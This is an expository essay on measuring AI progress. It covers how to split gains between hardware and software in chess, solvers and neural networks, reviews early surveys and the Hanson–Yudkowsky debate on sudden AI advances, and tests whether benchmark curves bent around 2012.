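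Driverless cars also encounter situations on public roads that no test included. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta when its cars had trouble with floods, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). It began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, paused them nationwide in May 2026 after problems with construction zones, and gradually resumed them from late July. On 5 November three cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco, and in a separate incident another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

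California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company again paused freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have raised its crash rate.

The task never stays fixed when cars are tested on open roads. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so old miles may be weak evidence about the current system. The roads change too. Teoh and colleagues cite earlier estimates that the Google project's crash rate was 64% lower than human drivers' (2017) and that Waymo's was 55% lower (2024), compared with 68% in their own study. These similar percentages could hide a large improvement, because the methods differed and Waymo had meanwhile removed the drivers and moved into busier cities. On a fixed test, they would suggest that progress had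 stalled.

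## Experiments that separate better programs from faster computers

Most benchmark records reflect both better programs and faster computers. Researchers can measure how much a program improved by running the old and new versions on the same computer. They can also run one program at several speeds to measure the effect of faster computers.

Suppose a chess program from 1990 has a rating of 2,000 on a computer from that year and 2,300 on a computer from 2000. A program from 2000 has a rating of 2,500 on the newer computer. Of the total gain of 500 points, 300 came from the faster computer and 200 from the better program, so software accounts for 40% of the progress.

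### What extra speed is worth

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of Belle against each other that differed only in how many levels ahead they searched. Grace reports that each extra level added about 200 Elo points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and fewer above 2,000. If each extra level requires six times the speed, 200 points per level equals about 77 points per doubling of speed (200 / log₂ 6).

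Thompson's matches were only 20 games long, too few to show how quickly the gains shrink. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) describes chess experiments in which the program searching one level deeper scored roughly 80%, a lead of about 240 rating points, with no clear decline at greater depths. In Othello and checkers, extra levels brought smaller and smaller benefits. Ernst Heinz then had the chess program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself at depths of 5 to 12 levels, enough to show with 95% confidence that returns diminish in chess too.

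In Go, the number of simulated games per move is a good measure of computing. Grace cites tests of three programs, Pachi, MoGo and FatMan, in which each doubling of simulations added around 100 points, again with diminishing returns. The tests also provide some evidence of software progress, since in 2008 MoGo needed 64 simulations per move to match the much weaker FatMan at 1,024.

Researchers can use figures like these to estimate the split between hardware and software even when nobody has rerun the old programs. The top rating on the Swedish chess list rose by about 500 points a decade. If computers double in speed every two years, a decade contains five doublings. At Belle's 77 points per doubling, hardware supplied about 385 of the 500 points, which leaves 23% of the gain for software. At the chess forums' 60 points, software's share is 40%, and at 30 points it is 70%. Grace describes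 the chess estimates as very noisy but consistent with hardware being responsible for about half of progress, though they are also consistent with many other splits.

### Chess programs on equal and older hardware

Direct comparisons are more reliable. Rybka 1.1, the best chess program of 2006, was about 200 Elo points weaker than Rybka 4.1 on equivalent hardware, so it would score about 24% against it. Almost all of this gain came in the 2008 jump, so it is a poor guide to the usual pace of improvement. Grace still uses it as evidence against David Levy and Monty Newborn, who had matched the ratings of 1978 to 1989 to search depth at 200 points per level. Their match would imply that better software contributed nothing to the rise in ratings.

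Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, offered prizes for a fuller test in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). The forum user hippke had already done half of it. He gave Stockfish 8, from 2016, less and less computing per move, then used published speeds of old processors to match each setting to a computer. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites the finding that a modern program on a single 486 PC from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue reached that level three years later with 480 specialised processors. The result for the 486 is an estimate, since nobody ran the games on a real one, and Christiano wanted more careful controls for memory.

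A later comparison used Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship. Stockfish 8 could have won with about a fiftieth of the computation Fritz used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of well over 1,000, so hardware contributed more than software on this measure. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, report a similar result from Tom Adamczewski, who compared chess engines at a fixed processor speed and found hardware roughly twice as important as software.

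### Solvers for integer programming

The cleanest case outside games is mixed integer programming, the problem of finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send on each route. Programs called solvers can prove that their plan is the best one, so any two that finish give equally good answers and differ only in speed.

Robert Bixby compared versions of the commercial solver CPLEX from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 real problems, apparently all on the same hardware. He started with 2,791 problems and removed duplicates, many problems that were too easy, and a few that were too hard. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) extended the series with Gurobi, a newer solver. Over 21 years, software improvements made solving about 500,000 times faster, a doubling every 13 months. Moore's law, the rough doubling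 of chip capacity every two years, implies a factor of about 1,500 over the same period.

Bixby ran the company that makes Gurobi, so he had a reason to show large gains. But when a solver failed to finish within 30,000 seconds, he recorded its time as 30,000, which made the older versions look faster than they were and understated the gains.

Later tests with both old and new computers found a more even split between hardware and software. Erdil and Besiroglu summarise work by Thorsten Koch and colleagues, who ran new solvers on old hardware and old solvers on new hardware. Between about 2001 and 2020, computers became about 20 times faster. Software became about 50 times faster at integer programming and nine times faster at linear programming, the simpler version that doesn't require whole-number answers. A factor of 50 in 19 years is a doubling every 3.4 years, much slower than in Bixby's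 series, although the problems were different.

Multiplying the gains for integer programming gives a total speedup of about 1,000 times. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined speedup since the early 2000s at between a thousand and a million times, so this figure is at the low end of its range.

Johannes Fichte and colleagues did a similar test with satisfiability solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values that meet a long list of conditions. They ran 2019 solvers on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so 20 years of better software helped about as much as 20 years of better hardware.

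### Training neural networks to a fixed score

Researchers can measure progress in training methods by fixing a target score and counting how much computation it takes to train a network to reach it. Hernandez and Brown chose AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, 79.1% with five guesses per image, and trained later networks until they matched it. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much computation per pass. Training to this accuracy therefore took 44 times less computation than it had seven years earlier, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Moore's law gave a smaller improvement over the same period, a factor of 11.

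The factor of 44 depends heavily on some of Hernandez and Brown's choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the factor to 30. They also gave the later networks, but not AlexNet, a smoother training schedule, which often made those networks look two to four times more efficient.

The method also leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. No earlier program had reached its score, so nobody can measure how much computing the older methods would have needed. Hernandez and Brown think such new capabilities are probably a larger part of progress than the savings they measured.

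Efficiency improved faster in translation, doubling every six months. The transformer matched a network from three years earlier with 61 times less computation.

Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to published results for 124 image networks. They estimate that the computing needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, halving every nine months reduces the computing needed by a factor of about 650, compared with about 10 for halving every 25 months and about 2 million for halving every 4 months.

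The halving time also depends on the target score. In their model, it is 7.7 months for 60% accuracy on a single guess, but less than one month for 88%. Old networks might not reach a high target with any realistic amount of computing, so almost all progress towards it looks like better software.

### How much computing power explains

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) examined 1,058 papers for a link between computing and scores. Computing explained 43% of the variation in ImageNet error rates, and halving the error took about 500 times as much computing, with a 95% interval of roughly 130 to 15,000. A steady improvement over time explained another 12%. Three years of that improvement had the same effect as a tenfold increase in computing, equivalent to doubling computing about every 11 months. This rate falls between the two other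 estimates for image networks.

Thompson, Ge and Manso applied the same approach to chess and Go. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings among 31 chess programs and 49% among 104 Go programs. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go.

These percentages measure how closely scores follow computing, not how much of the progress came from it. Chess software improved over the same decades as computers, so a line fitted to computing alone also includes gains from better programs. In Thompson, Ge and Manso's figures, the computing that chess programs used grew by 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that comes to 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year. This leaves fewer than four points a year for software, yet Rybka gained about 200 points in roughly five years on equal hardware.

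The paper bases its causal claim on engineers' own tests in each field. Those tests are good evidence that more computing helps, but not that it accounts for 88% of the improvement. The paper's own section on weather forecasts credits computing power together with "the algorithms needed to harness it".

### Why the split is not unique

The example at the start of this section left out one test, running the new program on the old computer. Suppose the program's rating there is only 2,050, because its programmers designed it for deep searches that the old computer cannot finish.

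| | 1990 computer | 2000 computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 program | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| 2000 program | 2,050 | 2,500 |

Hardware accounts for 300 of the 500 points gained and software for 200 if the computer is changed first, but changing the program first leaves software with 50 and hardware with 450. Software's share is therefore 40% or 10% depending on the order, because 150 of the points appear only when the new program runs on the new computer. Both orders would have given 40% if the new program had rated 2,200 on the old computer instead of 2,050.

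One solution is to average each change's contribution over every possible order of making the changes, which gives its Shapley value. Here software would get 125 points, or 25%. Erdil and Besiroglu use this method for image networks. They attribute 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 to better algorithms, but only 25% of the later improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L. Averaging is a fair convention for dividing a joint gain, but it doesn't establish which change deserves the credit.

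Christiano prefers to measure the joint gain separately. He proposed finding how little computing power a new engine needs to beat an old engine running on its original hardware, and how much extra computing power the old engine needs to beat the new one running on modern hardware. In his illustration, the new engine needs 1% of the old engine's computing power, a 100-fold gain, while the old engine would need 10,000 times the new engine's. The gap between these figures reflects how well the new engine suits bigger computers.

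Such joint gains are common in AI. Faster processors did little for Go programs until Monte Carlo tree search let them use the speed. Conversely, in 2022 Andrej Karpathy limited a small transformer to the amount of computing an image network had used in 1989, and it performed poorly. But he also more than halved the old network's error rate with modern training techniques and no extra computing or data, so some software improvements do not depend on bigger machines.

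### Did software supply half of progress?

Grace concluded in 2013 that software gains had been 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains, which puts software's share of the total improvement between a third and a half.

The table uses the results above to estimate roughly how much of each overall speedup came from software. Software and hardware speedups multiply, so the table compares their logarithms. For example, software's share for linear programming after 2001 is log 9 / (log 9 + log 20), or 42%. Two rows also use Bixby's data on linear programming, from Grace, and a separate estimate for integer programming from *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015).

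| Task | Period | Software | Hardware | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | before 2004 | 3,300× | 1,600× | 52% |
| Linear programming | 2001–2020 | 9× | 20× | 42% |
| Integer programming | 2001–2020 | 50× | 20× | 57% |
| Integer programming | 21 years from 1991 | 500,000× | 1,500× | 64% |
| Integer programming | 1991–2015 | 780,000× | 570,000× | 51% |
| Training to AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 44× | 11× | 61% |
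| Largest AI training runs | 2012–2018 | 25× | 300,000× | 20% |

Most of the shares are close to half, but they depend heavily on what counts as hardware. The two long series for integer programming give similar figures for software, but their hardware figures differ by a factor of almost 400, so they evidently describe different kinds of computer. The last row counts all the computing in the largest training runs, including what developers got by spending more and using more chips at once. In deep learning, the difference between faster computers and more computing is very large.

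The choice of field also makes software gains look larger because, as Grace warns, people tend to report on problems where progress was fast. In satisfiability contests between 2007 and 2011, repeated problems took 35% less time to solve on average after two years. By contrast, João Marques-Silva later collected problems to illustrate rapid progress, and the time to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, although it is unclear what hardware he used.

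Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this bias by starting from 57 textbooks. They traced 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the known methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, in some cases perhaps because the first method was already the best possible, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year. Improvements came in large, rare steps, whereas hardware improved smoothly.

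The gain from a better algorithm also depends on the size of the problem. A method that needs n × log₂ n steps instead of n² is about 100 times faster for a list of 1,000 items and about 50,000 times faster for a million. Sherry and Thompson found that 18% of algorithm families had improved faster than hardware on problems with a thousand items, 30% with a million and 43% with a billion.

Sherry and Thompson's study covers only methods that guarantee an exact answer, which excludes chess programs and neural networks, so it cannot measure how much of AI's progress came from software. It does show that generalising from a few well-known cases is risky. In 2010 a panel of scientists advising the US president wrote that gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors in many areas, but supported this with data from linear solvers alone. For the median algorithm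 family in Sherry and Thompson's collection, algorithms improved faster than hardware only on problems with more than a trillion items.

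## Early surveys across many fields and what was inferred from them

Between 2013 and 2020, several researchers collected progress records from many fields and looked for common patterns. Most of them wanted to know whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden leaps. They found mostly gradual progress, although smooth curves are weak evidence on that question. Some of their conclusions about language were out of date within two years.

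### Grace's six domains

Katja Grace wrote her 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI was interested in the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. Grace reasoned that software minds could improve as quickly as their algorithms, so the past progress of existing algorithms might indicate how long an intelligence explosion would take and how abrupt it would be. She also warned that AI researchers might be more productive than human ones and attract more money, which would make past rates of progress a poor guide.

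*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* covers logic solvers, chess and Go programs, factoring, physics simulations, planning problems such as integer programming, and machine learning. Its data came from contests, lists of records, experts' emails and other people's charts. MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* defines algorithmic progress as better performance on a fixed amount of hardware. Much of the data does not meet that definition, because Go programs could play online on any machine and factoring teams used increasing amounts of computing power.

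Some of the best data are on logic solvers, also called satisfiability solvers. Grace compared the fastest times for 189 practical and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive contests between 2007 and 2011. She divided each problem's later time by its earlier time and averaged the results, so that every problem counted equally. This can give a very different result from comparing total times. If one problem falls from 1 second to 0.9 and another from 1,000 seconds to 300, the average reduction is 40% on her measure, but the total time falls by 70%.

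| Original solving time | Problems | Average fall in time per year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 20 | 9% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 59 | 14% |
| Over 100 seconds | 110 | 24% |
| All | 189 | 19% |

Performance improved faster on harder problems, but results for individual problems varied enormously, and a few took two to ten times longer than before. Progress was uneven over time, at 13% a year in the first two years and 36% a year in the next two. The organisers changed the computers in 2011, though Grace doubts that this explains the whole difference. Her summary gives a range of 5% to 15% a year, which is lower than the 19% in her table.

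Factoring a large number means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give it. The record rose from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, a gain of 5.5 digits a year. But the computing time behind the records had grown about 10,000-fold since 1990, so the records don't show how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from greater effort. AI Impacts later estimated a gain of 4.5 digits a year over roughly half a century.

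The physics results came from a 2004 report that argued for more funding of large simulations. In its chart of fusion simulations, software contributed about as much as hardware. For simulations of magnetic materials, it credited faster computers with a 1,000-fold gain between 1970 and 1995 and better algorithms with a further 10-million-fold gain. Grace suspected that its writers had picked examples that showed progress.

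For machine learning, she reported "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy", with faster recent gains in some vision tasks. She also quoted a 2013 email in which Yann LeCun attributed AlexNet's success to a well-established method, very efficient code for graphics processors and eight months of trying out tricks.

Overall, Grace concluded that progress was mostly incremental on the scale of years. Gains varied a lot from one year to the next but were rarely zero.

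She advised readers to treat her figures as optimistic, because fast progress is more likely to be reported, and to prefer contests to examples chosen afterwards. Researchers may also improve what is easy to measure faster than what matters. For example, measuring speech recognition in one setting is easier than measuring the range of settings in which it works well.

### The surveys that followed

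In the January 2017 blog post *Performance Trends in AI*, Constantin concluded that deep learning had beaten earlier trends in image and speech recognition but not in chess, Go or language. She was unsure whether it had in translation or Atari games.

Her evidence on language came from tasks with long records. Programs had improved steadily at analogy questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, until they matched the average applicant. None of these programs used deep learning, and neither did the best system for recognising paraphrases. She suggested that deep learning might be better suited to images and sound than to symbols.

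Constantin first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing, then corrected herself. On a logarithmic scale of error, ImageNet results had improved roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012. Her evidence on translation was weaker because she compared top Arabic-to-English BLEU scores of 0.48 in 2008 and about 0.4 in 2012, which are not comparable if the test texts changed.

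In 2017, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) merged Grace's and Constantin's data with several other collections. EFF wanted to know which kinds of AI would soon need legal and political attention, and it invited researchers to add results. The collection also included problems that nobody had solved. One was writing programs from ordinary language, which EFF called "a very unsolved problem". Another was to "solve all other solved problems in this document, with a single system". EFF stopped updating the collection after 2017.

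The AI Index, a yearly report that also began in 2017, continued for longer. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* covered images, video and language, along with possible limitations of AI systems and trends in computing.

AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated Grace's findings with "low confidence" and noted that machine learning had sped up since. The group's larger project, last substantially updated in April 2020, looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. It found at least one jump of more than ten years' progress in 20 of them. Twelve trends had a jump of more than a century's progress that clearly departed from the earlier trend. Neither AlexNet nor any program on the Swedish chess list produced a jump of more than ten years' progress.

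The 32% figure is probably much too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for abrupt cases. *A prior for technological discontinuities* started from 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. Its author guessed that about a third of those would hold up under closer study, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%.

### Many small advances or a few large ones

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on Hanson's blog how sudden the arrival of powerful AI might be. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI project could "go FOOM", becoming far more capable than anything else "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades", as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Hanson also expected rapid change once AI could replace most workers, but he thought it would be spread across many systems and companies.

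In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson draws on research into innovation, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. A team gets far ahead only if it finds an unusually large improvement. He sees no sign that AI is different from other fields.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson, because it became superhuman at Go in three days without human knowledge of the game. He argued that, on Hanson's view, a single laboratory should not have been able to pull so far ahead, because adapting AI to a new task should require components from many companies.

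Hanson replied that one large earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence. The later history of Go also weakens Yudkowsky's argument about a lasting lead, since Zen soon matched most of the original AlphaGo's gains and KataGo made AlphaGo Zero's approach available to anyone. AlphaGo Zero's three days of training are less striking because they included millions of games. But Yudkowsky was right that a simple, general learning method could beat decades of specialised work.

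Hanson proposed using citations to test whether AI advances in unusually large steps. If it does, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of citations. But he pointed to a finding that citations follow almost the same distribution in most fields after adjusting for each field's average. That could mean that all fields advance in similar steps, or that citations reflect a paper's rank within its field and are a poor measure of how large an advance it made. Hanson acknowledged the second possibility but thought it unlikely.

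Hanson also offered an explanation for Grace's finding that software and hardware had improved at similar rates. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that researchers have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but need faster computers to explore them. If so, an AI that rewrote its own code would soon be held back by its hardware. Monte Carlo tree search fits this theory because it depends on fast processors, but modern training techniques improved a 1989 network without extra computing, which counts against it.

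### What smooth curves can show

The argument for expecting gradual change from AI is that most long benchmark series had no jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and that large jumps were rare in technology generally. AI Impacts' cases add some support, because jumps were much less common in measures of overall performance than in side features such as the size of a ship. People presumably work harder on a technology's main purpose, which leaves fewer easy gains for one project to find.

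But one large idea can also produce a smooth curve. After 2006, Monte Carlo tree search raised the ratings of Go programs quickly but fairly steadily over several years, as programmers refined it and computers got faster.

Small improvements can also produce a jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, but they didn't affect the speed record for crossing the ocean until one could fly far enough, and then the record rose about fourfold at once. If the Wright brothers' first aircraft had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. Driverless taxis had a similar threshold. Their test results improved for years, but they gave no rides without a driver until they were safe enough to run alone.

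Progress on individual benchmarks is less smooth when examined closely. EFF lists results on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Counting one record per date, the lowest error rate fell from 20% in July 2011 to 3.5% in February 2015 in eight steps. On a logarithmic scale, the three largest steps account for 69% of the improvement, compared with 38% if all eight had been equal. The largest step accounts for 33%, so no single advance dominates the improvement.

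Whether progress looked fast or slow depended on the scale. In January 2018, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* used the linear rise in chess ratings to argue that exponential growth in computing and algorithms could produce much slower growth in performance. A year earlier, Constantin had described the improvement in similar ratings as exponential, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Both descriptions are correct, so the chess curve cannot show whether self-improving AI would speed up.

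The benchmark records support Hanson slightly more than Yudkowsky, since large, lasting leads were rare. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares their predictions on side issues and also concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. Neither comparison tests their central disagreement, because human researchers produced all the recorded improvements, and an AI that did the research itself could change the rate of progress.

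### The costs that records leave out

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues objected that a record score leaves out what it took to get it. They list data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human work, computation, network facilities and time. In the simplest version of their framework, the value of a system to a particular user is

value = benefit from performance − total cost of the resources

Users value these things differently, so the paper also proposes comparing systems without combining the measures into a single total. Suppose system A reaches 90% accuracy with 10 hours of computing, B reaches 92% with 1,000 hours, and C reaches 90% with one hour. A chart of record accuracy would show only B as an improvement on A. But C is better than A for everyone, and the choice between B and C depends on the budget. B and C are on the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is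 better on one measure and at least as good on the others.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared DeepMind's programs by playing strength, computation and human input, and found that AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo on all three. AlphaZero was not on the Pareto front, but the comparison did not count its ability to play several games. Missing information limited the analysis. Of 20 Atari systems, 19 had full scores, but only two had a full account of the human work involved.

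The objection is a good reason not to credit every record to a better method. It matters less to someone who wants to know what machines can do at all, because a success that took vast resources still shows that the task is possible. The resources needed may then fall quickly, as they did for training a network to AlexNet's accuracy. Researchers can also hold some resources fixed, as the Atari benchmark that limits practice to two hours of play does. Human effort is harder to include, since papers rarely report failed experiments and, as Grace pointed out, a programmer may borrow many of the important ideas from other people.

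### Which inferences held up

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made unusually specific forecasts for 2017 and graded them afterwards. He gave an 80% chance that the best median Atari score at the end of the year would be between 300% and 500% of the human level, and it was. He also gave a 70% chance of superhuman play in Montezuma's Revenge, which did not happen. Extending the trend worked for the median score but not for a game in which agents had barely begun to score.

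According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away and unlikely to arrive without much warning.

| Inference | What happened |
|---|---|
| Grace: progress is incremental on the scale of years | Held for chess, but AlphaGo was four or five years ahead of other Go programs |
| Grace: machine learning has steeply diminishing gains in accuracy | A poor guide to images, where ImageNet error fell from 11.7% in 2013 to 2.25% in 2017 |
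| Constantin: deep-learning chess engines might improve with tuning | AlphaZero beat Stockfish within a year |
| Constantin: deep learning does not beat the trend in language | Pretrained networks overturned this in 2018 |
| Yudkowsky: simple learning methods can replace accumulated human expertise | Held in Go and chess, and to a large extent in language |
| Yudkowsky: one AI project could leave all others behind within weeks or hours | Has not happened |
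| Hanson: human-level AI is at least a century away | Now looks far too long, as single models handle many of the tasks in these surveys |

Constantin concluded more broadly that deep learning offered no empirical evidence of general AI in the near future. She quoted Brundage's view that researchers had found general ways to build narrow systems, but not general systems. This was a fair description of the evidence in January 2017. The transformer appeared five months later, and within a few years a single language model could translate, answer questions and write programs.

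The surveys had little chance of predicting this because they did not track generality over time. Constantin looked for estimates of how well systems transferred skills between fields and found none, and EFF could only list the problem as unsolved.

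## Whether the curves bent around 2012

The claim that deep learning bent the curves around 2012 can mean that scores jumped once, that their rate of improvement increased permanently, or that a period of stagnation ended. Benchmarks show examples of each, but the dates span about nine years.

### Three kinds of break

An error rate that falls by a constant percentage each year is a straight line on a logarithmic plot, so the three kinds of break look different there:

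- A one-time jump is a sudden drop. The line then continues at its old slope, and the field stays a fixed number of years ahead of the earlier trend.
- A lasting change of slope makes the line steeper from some date on, so the lead over the earlier trend keeps growing.
- The end of a plateau comes after a flat stretch. If the line then falls as steeply as it did before the plateau, progress has only returned to its old speed.

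A new method can make the line steeper without a jump if it starts worse than the old one but improves faster. This happened on TIMIT, a test of recognising basic speech sounds. *Summary and Future Directions* (2016), a textbook chapter from Microsoft Research, gives a 23.0% error rate for a deep network in 2009, when the best system using Gaussian mixtures, the older method, could reach 20.0%. Deep networks matched the older method in 2012, and EFF lists one at 17.7% in 2013.

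### Testing for a break in a short series

A common test fits one line to all the logarithms of the error rate, then fits separate lines before and after the suspected break. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than luck would produce:

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₂ is the same sum for the two lines, and n is the number of results. The two lines have four adjustable numbers, a height and a slope for each, so the test needs more than four results, preferably at least three on each side.

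ImageNet has eight winning error rates, from 2010 to 2017, and only two of them came before AlexNet. A single trend line falling by 33% a year leaves a residual sum of squares of S₁ = 0.145, while separate lines before and after AlexNet leave S₂ = 0.090. This gives F = 1.24. If there were no break, a value at least that high would occur by chance about 38% of the time, so this test does not show a clear break in 2012.

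This is mostly a weakness of the test. The slope before 2012 is based on only two points, which always fit a line exactly, so there is no way to estimate how reliable it is. The test also assumes that results are independent, although each winning team builds on earlier ones, and that nobody chose the break date by looking for a jump in the same data.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump in years instead. It puts AlexNet three years ahead of trend on the raw error rate, four on its logarithm and six on its reciprocal. The natural logarithm of the error rate fell by 0.089 between 2010 and 2011 and by 0.453 the next year, which is about five years of progress in one year, or four years ahead of trend.

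The result depends heavily on how one treats the older methods in 2012. The best entry with hand-designed features that year did not beat the 2011 winner. If 2012 counts as a year without progress for those methods, their average rate of improvement halves and AlexNet's lead grows to about ten years, AI Impacts' threshold for reporting a discontinuity.

The slope changed too, at least for a while. ImageNet error fell by 9% in the one interval before AlexNet, by 40% a year from 2012 to 2015, and by 21% a year from 2015 to 2017.

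MNIST, a test of 10,000 images of handwritten digits, has a longer history. In EFF's list, the lowest error rate fell about 2% a year between 2003 and 2010, from 0.40% to 0.35%, and then about 14% a year to 0.21% in 2013. A convolutional network had already set the 2003 record, so neural networks were competitive on this test long before progress sped up. But the improvement after 2010 was only 14 more images classified correctly.

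### Switchboard

The yearly fall in an error rate is

yearly fall = 1 − (later rate / earlier rate)^(1/years)

The error rate on telephone speech fell from 19.3% in 2000 to 15.2% in 2004, a yearly fall of 1 − (15.2/19.3)^(1/4), or about 6%. The table gives the yearly fall for other periods, calculated the same way with results from Saon and colleagues, the Microsoft chapter and the speech recognition section above.

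| Period | Error rate | Yearly fall | Same test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 15% | no |
| 2000–2004 | 19.3% to 15.2% | 6% | no |
| 2004–2015 | 15.2% to 8.0% | 6% | no |
| 2000–2012, Gaussian mixtures only | 19.3% to 14.5% | 2% | apparently |
| 2012–2017, deep networks | 13.3% to 5.5% | 16% | yes |
| 2004–2017 | 15.2% to 8.0% | 5% | apparently |
| 2017–2022 | 5.5% to 4.3% | 5% | yes |

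Error fell by about 6% a year both before 2004 and from 2004 to 2015, so on those averages deep learning did not bend the curve. But within the second period, there was little or no published improvement until 2011, and then error fell by about 16% a year. Whether the curve bent depends on whether the flat years are counted separately.

The record error rate fell only slightly in 2012, when a deep network lowered it from 14.5% to 13.3%, a relative reduction of 8%. The previous record belonged to a Gaussian system that made several passes and adapted to each speaker. Deep networks made a larger difference in a comparison of simple systems, where they cut the error rate from 23.6% to 16.1%.

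A better explanation may be that the 2004 test was harder. IBM's 2017 system had an error rate of 8.0% on what appears to be the 2004 test and 5.5% on the Switchboard part of the 2000 test, a ratio of about 1.45. If the same ratio held for IBM's 2004 system, its error rate on the Switchboard part would have been about 10.5%. Error would then have fallen by about 14% a year from 2000 to 2004, close to the rates for 1995–2000 and 2012–2017.

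On this reading, deep learning ended a plateau and restored the earlier pace. The correction is rough because it relies on a single system, and the 1995 figure comes from yet another test. But it would explain why published deep networks took until 2014 to reach 10.4%. Many were much simpler than IBM's 2004 system, and some had far less training data, so part of the rapid improvement after 2011 may have been catching up.

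The flat years may also have more to do with measurement than technology, because researchers had less reason to publish new results on telephone calls once NIST switched to recorded meetings.

### PASCAL VOC detection

Object detection has more results from before deep learning. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, tested R-CNN on the 2010 images. The best earlier scores on those images rose from 36.8 in 2010 to 40.4 in 2013, or 1.2 points a year. R-CNN reached 53.7 within about a year. At the earlier rate, that gain of 13.3 points would have taken 11 years, so the discontinuity is about ten years. It is about 12 years if progress is measured by the logarithm of the gap to a perfect score of 100.

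The estimated jump is much smaller on the 2007 test images. EFF lists scores of 35.4 in 2010 and 43.7 in 2012. At that rate, R-CNN's 58.5 in 2014 was less than two years ahead of trend. The 43.7 looks like an outlier, since no other method in that part of the list scored above 41.7, even in 2013. The larger estimate is therefore more believable, but including this one score removes most of the jump.

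Detection also provides some evidence for a lasting change of slope. Before R-CNN, the gap to a perfect score on the 2010 images shrank by about 2% a year. On COCO, it shrank by 12% a year from 2015 to 2017 and by about 9% a year from 2017 to 2023. But COCO was a new benchmark with a stricter score, and new benchmarks often have easy gains left.

### When deep learning reached each field

The sizes below come from the sections on each field and the calculations above.

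| Field | Date | Size of the change | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 2011–2012 | a third fewer errors than a similar system, 8% fewer than the best older one | end of a plateau |
| Image classification | 2012 | 36% fewer errors, or three to ten years | jump, then a steeper slope |
| Atari games | 2013 | beat earlier learning methods in 43 of 49 games by 2015 | no earlier trend |
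| Object detection | 2013–2014 | 40.4 to 53.7, or about ten years | jump, then probably a steeper slope |
| Translation | 2014 in research, 2016 in Google Translate | half a BLEU point at first, about four years by 2016 | steeper slope |
| Go | 2015 | four or five years | jump after a slow period |
| Chess | 2017 (AlphaZero), 2020 (Stockfish) | 90 to 168 points for Stockfish, or two to four years | small jump |

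Atari has no usable trend before deep learning because the benchmark was so new. In Seaquest, for example, the only two earlier scores EFF lists are 665 and 676, both from July 2012. DQN scored 1,705 the next year and 5,286 in 2015.

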